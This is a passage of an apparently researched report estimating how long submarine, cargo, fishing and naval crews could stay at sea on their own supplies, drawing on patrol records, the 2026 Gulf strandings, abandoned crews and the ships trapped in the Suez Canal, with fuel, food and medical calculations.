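Fuel also limits how long diesel-electric submarines can stay out. A boat that can travel 8,000 nautical miles at 8 knots has fuel for 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Drifting would make the fuel last longer, but the crew would still need electricity for light, heating, ventilation and water. Once the fuel is gone, the submarine has no heat or light and can't safely dive. A nuclear submarine that runs out of food still has heat and power, and its crew can choose where to go ashore.

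### Actual patrols

British patrols have grown much longer since the late 2010s:

| Return | Submarine | Reported length |
|---|---|---|
| About 2018 | HMS Vengeance | 131 days |
| The boat's next record | HMS Vengeance | 142 days |
| September 2023 | HMS Vigilant | 195 days |
| Early 2024 | HMS Vengeance | 201 days |
| March 2025 | Probably HMS Vanguard | 204 days |
| October 2025 | A Vanguard-class boat | 203 days |
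| April 2026 | HMS Vanguard | 205 days |
| 15 November 2026 | HMS Vengeance | 217 days |

The first two figures are Utley's recollections. EurAsian Times' *‘Serious Loss Of Life’ Feared By Medics* gives the 2023 figure and The Sunday Post the 2024 one. The 2025 patrols appear in Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) and Army Recognition (2025), and the 2026 patrols in The Maritime Executive's *217 Days Underwater* (2026). All these figures come from press reports or former crew members because the Royal Navy's policy is not to comment on patrol lengths.

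The length of the latest record patrol at least matches its reported dates. Altman and Newdick (2026) report in *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* that HMS Vengeance left on April 12 and returned on November 15, 217 days later.

HMS Warspite spent 111 days submerged in the South Atlantic in 1982–83, and HMS Vengeance has now stayed out for well over six months. Both patrols exceed the three months that Turchin and Green gave in 2017 as the longest known time underwater. Crews and machinery can therefore last longer than Turchin and Green assumed, although elsewhere in the paper they put the endurance of Ohio-class boats at three to six months.

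Most of these patrols ended when another submarine was ready to take over, not because food ran out or equipment failed. The 217-day patrol ran at least a week longer than planned because the relief boat developed a problem and had to go back to base, according to a report that Altman and Newdick cite. The 204-day patrol overran by about 92 days. The journalist Kefford wrote in *Our nuclear submarines are spending too long at sea* that the boat's return "had been hoped for" around mid-December 2024, after about 112 days, but it came back in March.

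The delays began in the dockyard, where HMS Vanguard's refit took almost seven years, four more than planned, and the other boats had to cover its patrols. George Allison, editor of the UK Defence Journal, describes a cycle in which aging submarines need more repairs, late repairs make the remaining patrols longer, and experienced people leave after long patrols, which slows the next round of maintenance. All four boats are past their 25-year design life, and for about a decade at least one has always been in a major refit.

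Patrols this long are unusual outside Britain, and used to be unusual there too. The Royal Navy designed its deterrent patrols to last 70 to 90 days, according to Forces News. On the previous generation of boats they rarely exceeded 60 or 70 days, according to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. American ballistic-missile submarines can stay hidden for up to three months, according to the military news site SOFREP, and their average patrol is usually given as 77 days. French patrols last around 70 days by most accounts. Russia's newest missile submarines are built for about 90 days at sea, though actual patrols may be shorter, and China keeps its patrol lengths secret. For the world as a whole, a 75-day patrol and 90 days of supplies are more realistic assumptions than the British records.

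### Attack submarines that were away for nearly a year

Two British attack submarines have been away from home for much longer than HMS Vengeance. HMS Trenchant returned in May 2013 after 335 days, and HMS Audacious in 2023 after 363. Both had outside support while deployed, so neither number measures how long a submarine can stay out unaided.

The British government's *Royal Navy submarine returns from longest patrol* (2013) reports that HMS Trenchant spent 4,700 hours (196 days) submerged, or 58% of its time away. At least 40 of the crew of about 170 were at home at any one time, and only seven people stayed for the whole deployment. The cooks made 103,350 meals, exactly enough to feed 130 people three meals a day for 265 days. That is about 70 days short of the full deployment, possibly because the crew ate elsewhere while the boat was in port.

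HMS Audacious relied on support throughout its deployment in the Mediterranean. It called at numerous ports, where allied countries gave it access to bases and supplies, and its engineers worked with specialist navy divers (Royal Navy, 2023). Crew members went on leave during planned maintenance, and many saw their families at Christmas. Only the navigating officer was deployed for all 363 days. The deployment shows that the submarine could keep operating far from its home base as long as other bases were open. Because of the port calls, it doesn't show that these submarines can operate "for extended periods without support", although the Royal Navy presents it as proof of that.

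American attack submarines also make long deployments. USS Texas came home in May 2026 after six months, according to the U.S. Navy (2026). A crew's chances in a catastrophe would depend on how recently it had restocked, not on how long it had been away.

### The 2024 food shortage

In October 2024, British newspapers reported that a crew had gone hungry on a six-month deterrent patrol because the submarine could not take on supplies at sea as planned. *Crew members on Royal Navy nuclear submarine left with 'low supplies'* (Evans, 2024) repeated an unnamed source's account to The Sun, a tabloid. The crew had to hand in chocolate and sweets, and the boat's small shop closed for fear of hoarding. Off-duty sailors were told to sleep and move as little as possible to burn fewer calories. Medical staff feared a "serious loss of life" because people were losing concentration or falling asleep during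 critical duties.

Kefford, who worked on the story, also wrote that the plans for resupply had been scrapped. Neither account identifies the submarine or includes the amount of food left. The navy replied only that it has robust procedures to keep crews safe. Earlier that year, The Sunday Post had reported that a crew, possibly on the same patrol, began to run out of food while waiting for its relief.

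The opinion article in the UK Defence Journal treats the episode as less unusual. It says that stocks often run low on ships and submarines, and that rationing may mean one sausage at breakfast instead of two. Routine rationing could explain the confiscated sweets, but not the order to sleep or the medics' warning, which suggest a real shortage if the source described them accurately.

The episode also shows why cutting rations is riskier on a submarine than in a shelter on land. A tired, hungry crew still has to run a reactor and control the boat's depth. A crew that surfaced in a quiet part of the ocean would have fewer duties and could probably manage on less food, but it would give up the protection of being underwater.

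It is not publicly known whether the crews on the 204-, 205- and 217-day patrols received food while at sea. Reports generally put a Vanguard-class boat's normal food supply at three to four months, and Defence Industry Europe's *HMS Vanguard completes longest strategic deterrent patrol in Royal Navy history* noted that this had led to speculation about secret deliveries. But a submarine has trouble holding its position beside a supply ship, and lowering stores from a helicopter means opening a hatch, which risks flooding unless the water is calm. Either method could also give away the boat's location. The UK Defence Journal article therefore considers deliveries during deterrent patrols unlikely.

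Articles by Royal Navy logisticians leave it unclear whether British ballistic-missile submarines are ever resupplied during a patrol. One article in Logistics Matters states that they go on patrol "without any opportunity for logistics replenishment". Another in the same issue describes deliveries of food and stores around the United Kingdom, and round-the-clock support in British waters for the deterrent. That support could have gone to a submarine before it left, or to other vessels that protect it, so it isn't evidence of a delivery during a patrol. But if the reports of the canceled 2024 resupply are right, the navy at least planned one.

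The American navy is more open about resupplying submarines at sea. Rear Admiral Blake Converse, who commanded its Pacific submarines, said that crews sometimes need food or parts sent to them, though he was speaking about submarines in general, not only those on deterrent patrol. SOFREP described delivery methods ranging from small drones to large cargo aircraft.

The record patrols can be explained without a secret delivery of food. If HMS Vengeance left with 75 tonnes of food for 160 people, each person had an average of 2.2 kg a day for 217 days. Altman and Newdick put the crew at about 140, which would raise the average to 2.5 kg. Both figures exceed the 1.7 kg NASA ration, though some of the weight would be packaging. With enough dried food, and perhaps smaller portions near the end, one load could have been enough. That possibility is the more useful one for a crew cut off by a catastrophe,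 because no delivery would be coming.

### How much food would be left

A submarine's remaining stores, like any other vessel's, depend on when in the trip the catastrophe begins. If a boat sails with $S$ days of food for a patrol of $P$ days, its crew has on average been eating for half the patrol, which leaves

$$\bar{R} = S - \frac{P}{2}.$$

A submarine that starts a 75-day patrol with 90 days of food has an average of 52.5 days of food left over the course of the patrol. A crew that had just left port would have 90 days, and one about to return would have 15. If the crew immediately cut rations to 60%, the food would last two-thirds longer, or 87.5 days on average, with a range of 25 to 150.

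When the question is whether anyone at all outlasts a danger, the best-supplied boat matters more than the average one. If $n$ submarines are at random points in their patrols, the one that left most recently has on average

$$S - \frac{P}{n+1}$$

days of food left. With 12 ballistic-missile submarines on patrol, a number within the range estimated for the whole world, that comes to 84 days on full rations or 140 days on 60% rations. Even the luckiest crew would probably have less than five months, unless it had sailed with much more than 90 days of food.

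Attack submarines have smaller storerooms than ballistic-missile submarines, but they can have more food left on average because they restock more often. One that carries 75 days of food and fills up at a port every 30 days has an average of 60 days left, more than the ballistic-missile submarine in the first example. The frequent port calls also increase contact with the shore, which could bring an infection aboard.

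Crews on very long patrols are especially well supplied only if they loaded extra food to match. With a fixed stock, each extra day of patrol lowers the average amount of food remaining during the patrol by half a day's supply. A boat that sails with 120 days of food has an average of 70 days left during a 100-day patrol and 60 during a 120-day patrol. If the patrol was supposed to be short and the relief boat is late, the crew may have eaten full meals for months before learning that the food had to last.

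The crew on the British patrol of 2024–25 had hoped to be home after about 112 days but stayed out for 204, so about 45% of the patrol came after the hoped-for return. If the boat had left with only 120 days of food and the crew had eaten normally, about eight days of food would have remained when the extension began. The patrol lasted another three months, so the crew must have started with more food, cut its rations, received a delivery, or done some combination of these.

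A crew that has already cut its rations is less able to stretch the food it has left. Suppose a boat carries 120 days of full rations and serves 60% portions from the start, so the food lasts 200 days. On day 150 it has enough for 50 more days at that level. An ordinary boat halfway through its patrol has enough for 87 days at 60%, and its crew is well fed when rationing begins.

On a 205-day patrol, 56% of the days come after day 90. If patrols remain that long and a catastrophe happens at a random moment, the British crew on patrol will more likely than not be past the capacity of its freezer and living mostly on canned and dried food. The Maritime Executive reported that three of the four boats were at sea together in October 2026, which could allow shorter patrols.

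### Could one load of food last five years?

The largest claim about submarine endurance comes from a calculation by Turchin and Green. An Ohio-class submarine has room for 24 Trident II missiles of 59 tonnes each, or 1,416 tonnes in total. They replace the missiles with the same weight of supplies and allow 5 kg per person per day for a crew of 155:

$$\frac{1{,}416{,}000\ \text{kg}}{155 \times 5\ \text{kg per day}} \approx 1{,}827\ \text{days} \approx 5\ \text{years}$$

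The arithmetic is correct. The load would be almost 19 times the weight of food that a British ballistic-missile submarine now carries. The 5 kg allowance is generous because it covers medicine, clothing, survival equipment and spare parts as well as food. Turchin and Green suggest 2 to 3 kg might be enough, and note that 600 g of dry rice would supply 2,100 kilocalories.

The calculation accounts only for weight, but most food is less dense than a missile, so the same weight takes up more space. A Trident II is about 13.4 meters long and 2.1 meters wide, so 24 of them fill roughly 1,100 cubic meters. Loose rice weighs about 0.8 tonnes per cubic meter, and boxes of mixed food perhaps 0.5. That space would hold about 880 tonnes of rice or 550 tonnes of mixed food, instead of the 1,416 tonnes calculated by weight. The next table shows how long each load would last.

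| Supplies in the missile space | 5 kg per person per day | 2.5 kg | 1.7 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,416 tonnes (the weight of the missiles) | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 14.7 years |
| 880 tonnes (as dense as loose rice) | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 550 tonnes (boxed mixed food) | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

Five years looks achievable, but only with a smaller allowance than Turchin and Green used. Boxed supplies would last about two years at 5 kg a day. Boxed food could last more than five years if the crew ate the equivalent of NASA rations and stored its other supplies elsewhere. The food would also have to stay edible that long without refrigeration, and the crew would need a way to reach it inside tall, narrow missile tubes.

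None of this helps a submarine already on patrol. Workers would have to remove the missiles and load the food in port before the catastrophe, which means giving up the boat's military purpose. A crew that fired its missiles at sea would have room in the tubes but no extra food to store there.

A converted boat would also have to keep working for five years. Turchin and Green distinguish between medium overhauls every few years, mainly to deal with corrosion, and large ones in which a dockyard replaces many parts and refuels the reactor. They judge that a submarine could keep working for about five years at most without an overhaul in port, but they give no calculation or example to support this. They also say that Ohio-class boats are planned to go 15 years between major overhauls. Both figures can be right, because a submarine normally gets a good deal of smaller maintenance in port between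 major overhauls.

Photographs of HMS Vengeance returning after seven months at sea show brownish-green growth over much of the hull, rust where sound-absorbing tiles had fallen off, and worn masts. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, told Altman and Newdick that it looked like the dirtiest and rustiest submarine in service, which he took as a sign of a job well done. Much of the visible damage affects stealth and speed, which would matter less to a crew that only wanted to stay alive. Growth inside the seawater pipes that cool the machinery and corrosion in the valves that keep the sea out would be more serious.

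Turchin and Green suggest that a refuge submarine could stay in one place to reduce wear on its engines. Once the immediate danger had passed, it could also spend much of its time on the surface, where divers could clean parts of the hull. But staying still might foul the hull faster, because barnacles and weed settle more easily on a hull that isn't moving.

The record patrol of 217 days is only weak evidence that a submarine could stay out for five years, because it covers about 12% of that time. If faults too serious for the crew to repair occur at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of getting through $t$ years without one is $e^{-\lambda t}$. At an average of one such fault every ten years, a boat has a 94% chance of completing 217 days and a 61% chance of completing five years. At one every two years, the chances are 74% and 8%. A successful seven-month patrol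 would be unsurprising at either rate. The actual rate is not public, and it would probably rise as worn parts went unreplaced.

For the submarines now at sea, food is a tighter limit than overhauls. A crew with 50 to 90 days of food, or even seven months' worth, would have to find more or go ashore years before corrosion forced it ashore.

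## How long merchant, fishing, cruise and naval ships can stay out

Most surface ships would also run out of food first. Unlike nuclear submarines, though, they burn fuel every day, and without it they lose their fresh water, refrigeration and heat as well as their engines.

Few published figures exist for how much food merchant ships carry. Hormuz Tracker (2026), an anonymous website about the shipping crisis in the Persian Gulf, gives a typical range of 45 to 60 days. This is weak evidence, though the lower end of the range matches the assumption behind the earlier estimate of how many people could stay out for a month. The other values in the table are rough and assume ships of ordinary size with full storerooms and tanks.

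| Vessel | Food | Fuel | Fresh water | Likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-going cargo ship or tanker | 45–60 days | 15,000–25,000 nautical miles, or 45–75 days at normal speed | Makes 15–30 tonnes a day while the main engine runs | Food, or water if the ship is at anchor |
| Coastal cargo ship | 7–14 days | 10–20 days | Mostly what is in the tanks | Food |
| Factory trawler | 60 days, plus the catch | 40–60 days of fishing | Makes 10–30 tonnes a day | Fuel |
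| Smaller fishing vessel that carries ice | 10–20 days, plus the catch | 2–4 weeks | Mostly what is in the tanks | Fuel or water |
| Cruise ship | About 10 days | 10–20 days at normal speed | Makes over 1,000 tonnes a day | Food |
| Destroyer or frigate | 30–45 days | 4,000–7,000 nautical miles, or 9–16 days | Makes 50–100 tonnes a day | Fuel |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft carrier | 60–90 days | More than 20 years for the ship, but only weeks for its aircraft | Makes about 1,500 tonnes a day | Food |

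### Making fuel last

The power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a ship that halves its speed needs about an eighth of the power. The generators that run its lights, pumps and refrigerators burn fuel at much the same rate however fast it is moving. A ship with $F$ tonnes of fuel left can therefore keep going for

$$D=\frac{F}{av^3+h}$$

days, where $v$ is its speed in knots, $h$ is the fuel its generators burn each day, and $a$ is a constant that depends on the ship.

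Suppose a bulk carrier has 1,500 tonnes of fuel left. Its main engine burns 30 tonnes a day at 14 knots, and its generators burn 3 tonnes a day.

| Speed | Fuel burned per day | Days until the fuel runs out | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 knots | 33 tonnes | 45 | 15,300 nautical miles |
| 10 knots | 13.9 tonnes | 108 | 25,800 nautical miles |
| 7 knots | 6.8 tonnes | 222 | 37,300 nautical miles |
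| 5 knots | 4.4 tonnes | 343 | 41,200 nautical miles |
| Drifting | 3 tonnes | 500 | None under power |

The ship goes farthest at about 5 knots, when the main engine burns half as much fuel as the generators. If the crew let the ship drift and turned off enough equipment to burn only 1 tonne of fuel a day, the supply would last about four years.

Real savings would be smaller. Wind, waves and a fouled hull matter more at low speed, and a large diesel engine clogs with soot if it runs for weeks at very low power. The crew would probably do better to sail for a few days and then drift. But a ship that drifts at 1 knot covers more than 700 nautical miles in a month and may run aground, and its anchors only reach the bottom in shallow water. The crew would have to save some fuel to steer clear of land and, later, to reach a good place to go ashore.

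Cruise ships gain much less from slowing down because their cabins, kitchens and air conditioning use so much electricity. A ship drawing 8 megawatts would burn about 38 tonnes of fuel a day even while standing still, so 2,000 tonnes would last 52 days. The food would run out long before that, since a ten-day supply would last only 20 days even at half portions.

When a ship runs out of fuel, its generators stop. International rules require cargo ships to have 18 hours of emergency electricity and passenger ships to have 36. After that, the freezers warm up, the cabins get cold in high latitudes, and the crew can no longer pump out water that leaks into the hull.

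A ship can run short of fresh water while it still has plenty of fuel. Most large cargo ships have an evaporator, which boils seawater at low pressure using waste heat from the main engine. When the ship anchors or drifts, the main engine stops and the evaporator loses its heat. Some crews can heat the evaporator with steam from a boiler, which burns extra fuel. Other ships force seawater through membranes, which takes only electricity. The generators would burn perhaps 2 kg of fuel to make each tonne of water this way.

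Washing mostly determines how long the water in the tanks lasts. A crew of 20 that uses 150 liters per person per day empties a 200-tonne tank in 67 days. If each person used only 5 liters a day, for drinking and cooking, the same tank would last more than five years. Rain could also help, since 10 mm falling on 1,000 square meters of clean deck comes to 10 tonnes, enough for 100 days at the lower rate.

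### Ships with food in their holds

A few merchant crews have far more food within reach than their storerooms contain. A bulk carrier might hold 60,000 tonnes of wheat, at about 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram. If each person eats 2,500 kilocalories a day, that comes to

$$\frac{60{,}000{,}000\ \text{kg}\times 3{,}400\ \text{kcal/kg}}{2{,}500\ \text{kcal/day}\times 365\ \text{days}}\approx 220{,}000\ \text{person-years},$$

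where a person-year is the food one person eats in a year. A crew of 20 would need 11,000 years to finish it.

Most of the grain would rot before anyone could eat it. Dry grain can keep for years, but water that leaks through a hatch cover or condenses inside the hold lets mold grow, and damp grain heats up and spoils the grain around it. This may not matter, because the crew would eat only 5.4 tonnes a year. If 99.9% of the cargo spoiled, the remaining 60 tonnes would still last 11 years. The crew would have to keep finding the unspoiled grain, though, and moldy grain can be poisonous.

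Entering a hold to get grain can also kill people. Exporters often have the cargo treated with tablets that release phosphine, a toxic gas that keeps killing insects during the voyage. The grain itself can use up the oxygen in a closed hold. A crew that knew this would open the hatches and let the hold air out before anyone climbed in.

Wheat has enough protein but almost no vitamin C, and scurvy usually appears after one to three months without any. About 10 mg a day prevents it, so a kilogram of pure vitamin C would protect 20 people for more than 13 years if it didn't degrade, but few ships carry that much. The crew could soak and sprout some of the grain for a little vitamin C, and catch fish for vitamin B12 and fat. A cargo of soybeans would supply more protein and oil than wheat and could also be sprouted, but soybeans have to be well cooked.

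Cooking uses little fuel. If boiling food for 20 people takes 17 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, a generator burns about 4 kg of fuel a day, or 1.5 tonnes a year. A large generator wastes a lot of fuel when it supplies so little power, so the crew would want to use a small one or build a stove. A stove could also burn dry grain, which gives roughly 40% as much heat per kilogram as diesel. Repairs are therefore the hardest limit, because grain can replace diesel for cooking but can't replace broken parts such as fuel pumps.

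Little's law gives a rough count of such ships. If ships carry 550 million tonnes of grain and soybeans a year in cargoes that average 50,000 tonnes, they make 11,000 loaded voyages. If each cargo spends 30 days aboard, about 900 ships are carrying one at any moment:

$$11{,}000 \times \frac{30}{365} \approx 900.$$

At 20 to 40 days per cargo, the range is 600 to 1,200 ships. Nine hundred ships are about 1% of the merchant fleet and, at 20 people each, carry 18,000 people. About half of them would have more than a month of ordinary stores left anyway, so counting the grain adds only about 9,000 people to the 580,000 who could stay out for a month.

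The cargoes could be more useful to other people than to the crews carrying them. Ten tonnes of grain would feed another ship's crew of 20 for almost two years, and many bulk carriers have cranes that could lower it into a boat. All 900 cargoes would total 45 million tonnes, enough calories for about 170 million people for a year, if the ships could reach those people.

Other food cargoes are less useful. A container ship may carry thousands of tonnes of food, but the crew can't easily open a container in the middle of a stack, and most large container ships have no cranes to move the containers. Refrigerated containers also need constant power. A tanker carrying 40,000 tonnes of diesel could run its generators for 36 years at 3 tonnes a day. Its crew would have light, water and refrigeration but, unlike a grain ship's crew, would need to get food from another ship.

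### Fishing vessels

A factory trawler that can hold 500 tonnes of frozen fillets carries about 250 tonnes on average over a trip. At 800 kilocalories per kilogram, typical of cod and other lean fish, that would feed a crew of 50 for 1,600 days, or more than four years.

The crew couldn't live on lean fish alone. To get 2,500 kilocalories a day from it, a person would have to eat more than 3 kg, containing about 560 g of protein, roughly twice what the liver can process. The crew would also need fat or starch from fish livers, cooking oil, flour or an oily fish such as mackerel. If the freezer draws 150 kilowatts, it uses about 0.8 tonnes of fuel a day, so 300 tonnes would last just over a year with the main engine off. The crew would have to dry or salt much of the fish before the fuel ran out.

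Smaller vessels often keep their catch on ice loaded in port, and they go home when it melts. A crew fishing only to feed itself would depend much less on ice, because it could eat each day's fish fresh. A crew of 13 living mainly on oily fish would need about 30 kg of whole fish a day. Fishing fleets burn very roughly half a liter of fuel for each kilogram they land, so that catch would take about 15 liters a day. Lights, radio, pumps and short moves might bring the total to 100 liters a day, and at that rate 50,000 liters would last 500 days. Fishing with handlines and nets from a drifting boat would use less.

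Fishing crews could therefore outlast most merchant crews if they fished only to feed themselves, had enough drinking water and stayed where there were fish. This does not account for how a nuclear war might affect fish stocks.

### Warships and replenishment at sea

A destroyer makes plenty of fresh water and carries at least a month of food, but at normal speed it would need more fuel in about ten days. Navies solve this with replenishment at sea. The warship and a supply ship sail side by side, a few tens of meters apart, and the crews pass a fuel hose across on a tight wire. Food and spare parts go over on a similar line or by helicopter.

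RFA Tidespring, a tanker that supports the Royal Navy, resupplied ships at sea 79 times while accompanying a British aircraft carrier and its escorts in 2025. According to the Royal Navy's *Spring comes to Plymouth as RFA tanker completes 291-day mission* (2026), it delivered more than 30,000 cubic meters of diesel and 4,200 of aviation fuel, along with food and water. Ships of Tidespring's class hold about 19,000 cubic meters of fuel, so the tanker must have refilled at least once. A long naval deployment therefore depends on a working supply chain, as did the year-long submarine deployments that relied on friendly ports.

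The British carrier burns fuel oil, but it would still have needed the tanker if it were nuclear-powered. A nuclear-powered American carrier needs fuel for its aircraft and food for about 5,000 people, who eat 10 tonnes a day at 2 kg each. After a catastrophe the captain could stop flying, and the crew would then have power and water for years but food for two or three months at most. The ship also holds roughly 11,000 cubic meters of aviation fuel, which its escorts can burn, enough for 25 transfers of Tidespring's average size.

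A naval group that had a full supply ship with it when the catastrophe began could stay out longer than its other ships' stores would allow. It could also look for merchant ships carrying diesel or grain. Navies have the boats, helicopters and practice to move cargo between ships, which most merchant crews lack.

### The Gulf in 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel trapped about 20,000 seafarers in the Persian Gulf when it began on February 28, 2026. The only way out by sea is the Strait of Hormuz, where ships were coming under attack.

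Counts of the stranded ships vary widely. In March, Arab News' *Ship crews ration food in Iran blockade* (2026) counted 3,200 vessels with about six people on each, so it probably included many small local craft. Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported 11,000 people on 600 vessels when the IMO began an evacuation in late June, or about 18 per vessel, which is a normal crew for a cargo ship.

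The evacuation brought out 136 ships and 2,900 people from June 23 to 26. It stopped because the agency could no longer assure their safety, its secretary-general said in IMO's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). About 6,000 seafarers were still trapped in early July. The Maritime Executive's *400 Ships and 6,000 Seafarers Are Still Unable to Depart Persian Gulf* gave the same number in late August, six months into the war. The evacuation was still on hold in October, according to IMO's industry updates page, *Middle East*. By November 11 the conflict had killed at least 25 seafarers, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Calls for All Parties in Hormuz Crisis to Respect Seafarer Safety* (2026).

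Shortages began in the third week, about when one would expect if an ocean-going ship has between 15 and 45 days of food left at a random moment. That week, an official of the International Transport Workers' Federation told the news agency AFP that crews were texting about low food, water and fuel, which they had not done at first. The captain of a ship with 95 people aboard said it needed new provisions every 10 to 15 days. His crew had loaded supplies the week before but was already rationing food and water in case the next delivery didn't come.

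Water was an early problem. Arab News reported that the crew of a small refueling boat off Iraq ran out of drinking water and boiled what they had left for washing. *Seafarers Trapped By Hormuz Crisis Face Growing Humanitarian Emergency* (Schuler, 2026) quotes a maritime expert who had heard that a port refused to let a ship dock after the ship ran out of water. *Ships stuck in Persian Gulf for over a month* (Rediff, 2026) reports that some Chinese crews filmed themselves collecting drips from air conditioners to wash with, and that others caught tuna and squid. A welfare worker told The National (*'Sitting ducks'*, 2026) that fresh water was especially hard to replace. Part of the reason may be that ships at anchor stop their engines and lose the heat their evaporators need to make fresh water. Crews also avoid making drinking water from dirty coastal seawater.

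Dickinson (2026) reported for the UN's news service, in *‘No precedent’ for seafarers caught in war zone in post-WW2 era*, that companies in Saudi Arabia and Oman supplied the ships with food, water and fuel. The Saudi authorities helped the IMO tell shipping companies how to reach the suppliers. Boats from nearby ports delivered the goods, according to The Week's *Life on board the ships stranded in the Persian Gulf*, but prices rose steeply. Rediff reported that mangoes cost about $31 a kilogram and that Fujairah, a port where ships usually restock, was attacked repeatedly.

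Supplies did not reach all crews equally. Employers told the ITF that they had no trouble ordering provisions, and the ITF's official concluded that the crews asking for help must have "unserious employers". Infomarine reported that in the eighth week the head of the IMO thanked countries in the region for their help but still warned that water, food and fuel would start to run short.

The crews who stayed longest could hardly have lasted on their original stores. A ship with 45 days of food on February 28 would have run out in mid-April on full rations, or in mid-May at 60%. Abhijit Chopra, captain of a crude oil tanker, had been waiting at anchor with his crew of 21 for more than 120 days when he spoke to Soon and Stapczynski for *The Race To Rescue 8,000 Sailors Still Stranded Behind Hormuz* (2026). They ate together and sang old Hindi songs at karaoke to keep their spirits up. Their experience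 is good evidence that a small crew can put up with four months of danger and boredom, but little evidence of how long a ship can last without outside help.

Medical care and morale also suffered. The welfare worker told The National that a sick chief engineer died because he could not get off his ship. Sailors told The Week that knives on their ships were controlled more tightly than usual to stop anyone from harming themselves or others.

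### Crews stuck aboard without a war

Far more people were stuck on ships during the pandemic. Governments closed their borders to travelers in 2020, so replacement crews could not reach the ships and the people aboard could not go home. The number working past the end of their contracts peaked at about 400,000 in late 2020. Some stayed aboard for more than 17 months.

Ports closed to crews, but their ships kept trading and could still buy food, fuel and spare parts there. The crisis shows that many people can live and work at sea for well over a year, though often exhausted and sometimes in despair. Because the ships were resupplied, it doesn't show how long crews could last without outside supplies.

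Abandoned crews come closer to being cut off. Seafarers count as abandoned if the shipowner fails to pay for their journey home, leaves them without necessary support, breaks off contact or fails to pay their wages for two months. ITF (2026) recorded 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, up from 4,726 on 312 ships the year before. The joint database of the IMO and the International Labour Organization lists 6,264 people but only 364 vessels, according to Nautilus International (2026). It gained another 103 cases in the first three months of 2026.

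Crews can qualify as abandoned over unpaid wages alone, so not all of these crews were hungry. But many of the 1,501 seafarers who asked the ITF for help in the first five months of 2025 had no food, water or access to a port, often for months, according to Marine Link's *Seafarer Abandonment in 2025 Poised to Pass 2024 Record* (2025). Four Indian seafarers had been aboard the Eleen Armonia off Nigeria without pay since June 2025 and were still there when the ITF published its figures early in 2026. The National reported that one of the captains trapped in the Gulf had earlier spent almost two years on an abandoned ship off the United Arab Emirates.

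When the owner stops paying, supplies usually come from unions, seafarers' charities, port agents or the ship's insurer. An international convention requires shipowners to have insurance or another financial guarantee that covers food, water, fuel, medical care and the journey home. Nautilus International reports that 185 of the 409 abandonment cases in 2025 involved ships without such cover. Those crews depended even more on charity and on people ashore who could bring supplies by boat.

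### The ships trapped in the Suez Canal

War trapped 15 merchant ships in the Suez Canal on June 5, 1967, and they stayed there for eight years. Fourteen were in the Great Bitter Lake, a wide stretch of water about halfway along the canal, between the Egyptian and Israeli armies. A 1975 account, republished by FreightWaves, is about the German cargo ship Münsterland.

An Egyptian agency brought the crews essential supplies, with many delays at first. The men also fished in the lake and began to eat the cargo. The Münsterland had 300 tonnes of pears and 57 tonnes of eggs in its refrigerated holds, as well as meat, butter and grapes. The account gives the number of eggs as almost 8 million, but 57 tonnes is closer to 1 million. Even so, the eggs had enough calories to feed the 24 men still aboard for about three years, as long as the refrigeration kept working. The crews traded food, and the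 crew of a Swedish ship made "fresh milk" from eggs and dried milk.

Nobody had to stay for the full eight years. In August 1967, 21 new men flew out to the Münsterland to replace 21 who flew home. The ship's crew shrank to 13 that October and later to ten, and in 1969 ten men took charge of four ships moored together. By 1970, only about 50 people were left on the lake. In 1972, four men from a Norwegian firm took over the maintenance of the Münsterland's group. According to the account, no crew member was harmed, despite artillery duels across the lake.

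The ships had unusually easy conditions. The lake was sheltered and the air so dry that the Münsterland had hardly any rust, though barnacles covered its hull. In the early years the crew ran the engines on monthly trips around the lake. The wool, hides and steel in the hold were still in good condition in 1975, but most of the food tins had burst and ruined the cargo near them. Extra crew members and Egyptian craftsmen spent months repairing the ship before it could leave.

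Only two of the 15 ships could move under their own power when the canal reopened, according to The Space Review. The Münsterland was one of them. A crew in the open ocean would have rougher water, damper air and no craftsmen from shore, so on a ship with a hold full of grain, the engine would probably fail long before the food ran out.

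## Illness aboard: what a crew can treat and what isolation keeps out

A crew with food, water and a working ship can still lose people to illness. Almost every vessel depends on hospitals ashore for patients who need more than basic care, and a catastrophe might leave none operating. In a pandemic, though, isolation could save the crew, because a disease on land can't reach a ship that left before it spread and has met nobody since.

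### Who looks after the sick

An American submarine sails with one medic, an independent duty corpsman, who is a sailor and not a doctor. *An Overview of the Unique Field of Submarine Medicine* (Beardslee, Lawson and Regis, 2019) puts the corpsman, who trains for 16 months, roughly on the level of a physician assistant or nurse practitioner. The examination room on a Virginia-class attack submarine is about the size of a closet, while a ballistic-missile submarine has space for a full examination table.

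The navy requires a submarine to carry antibiotics, strong painkillers, psychiatric drugs, bandages and kits for minor procedures. The corpsman also has oxygen, intravenous fluids, and tools for draining an abscess or inserting a chest tube. Laboratory tests cover little more than urine, blood sugar, red blood cells and hidden blood in the stool. For difficult cases, the corpsman messages a navy doctor ashore. The reply usually arrives within a few hours but can take a day if the submarine is not in a position to receive it.

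British ballistic-missile submarines carry a junior doctor, mainly to avoid surfacing to send patients ashore. Scutt and O'Shea (2009), in *Morbidity rates on Vanguard Class submarines during nuclear deterrent*, note that this doctor has basic surgical equipment but no diagnostic equipment, and cannot consult a senior colleague. American ballistic-missile submarines also carried doctors from 1959 until the 1970s, according to the U.S. Navy. According to DVIDS, the American military's media service, the supply of doctors shrank when the draft ended, and a navy report found that corpsmen could do most of the work.

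Small surface warships also rely on corpsmen, but an aircraft carrier has at least 50 medical staff, including at least three fully qualified doctors, who can provide surgery aboard, according to Beardslee and colleagues. On civilian ships, the international convention on seafarers' working conditions requires a doctor only if a ship carries 100 or more people on international voyages of more than three days. This rule covers cruise ships but not ordinary cargo ships, where an officer with a short medical course treats patients and manages the medicine chest alongside other duties. The chest usually holds antibiotics, painkillers, emergency drugs, dressings, splints and a printed medical guide.

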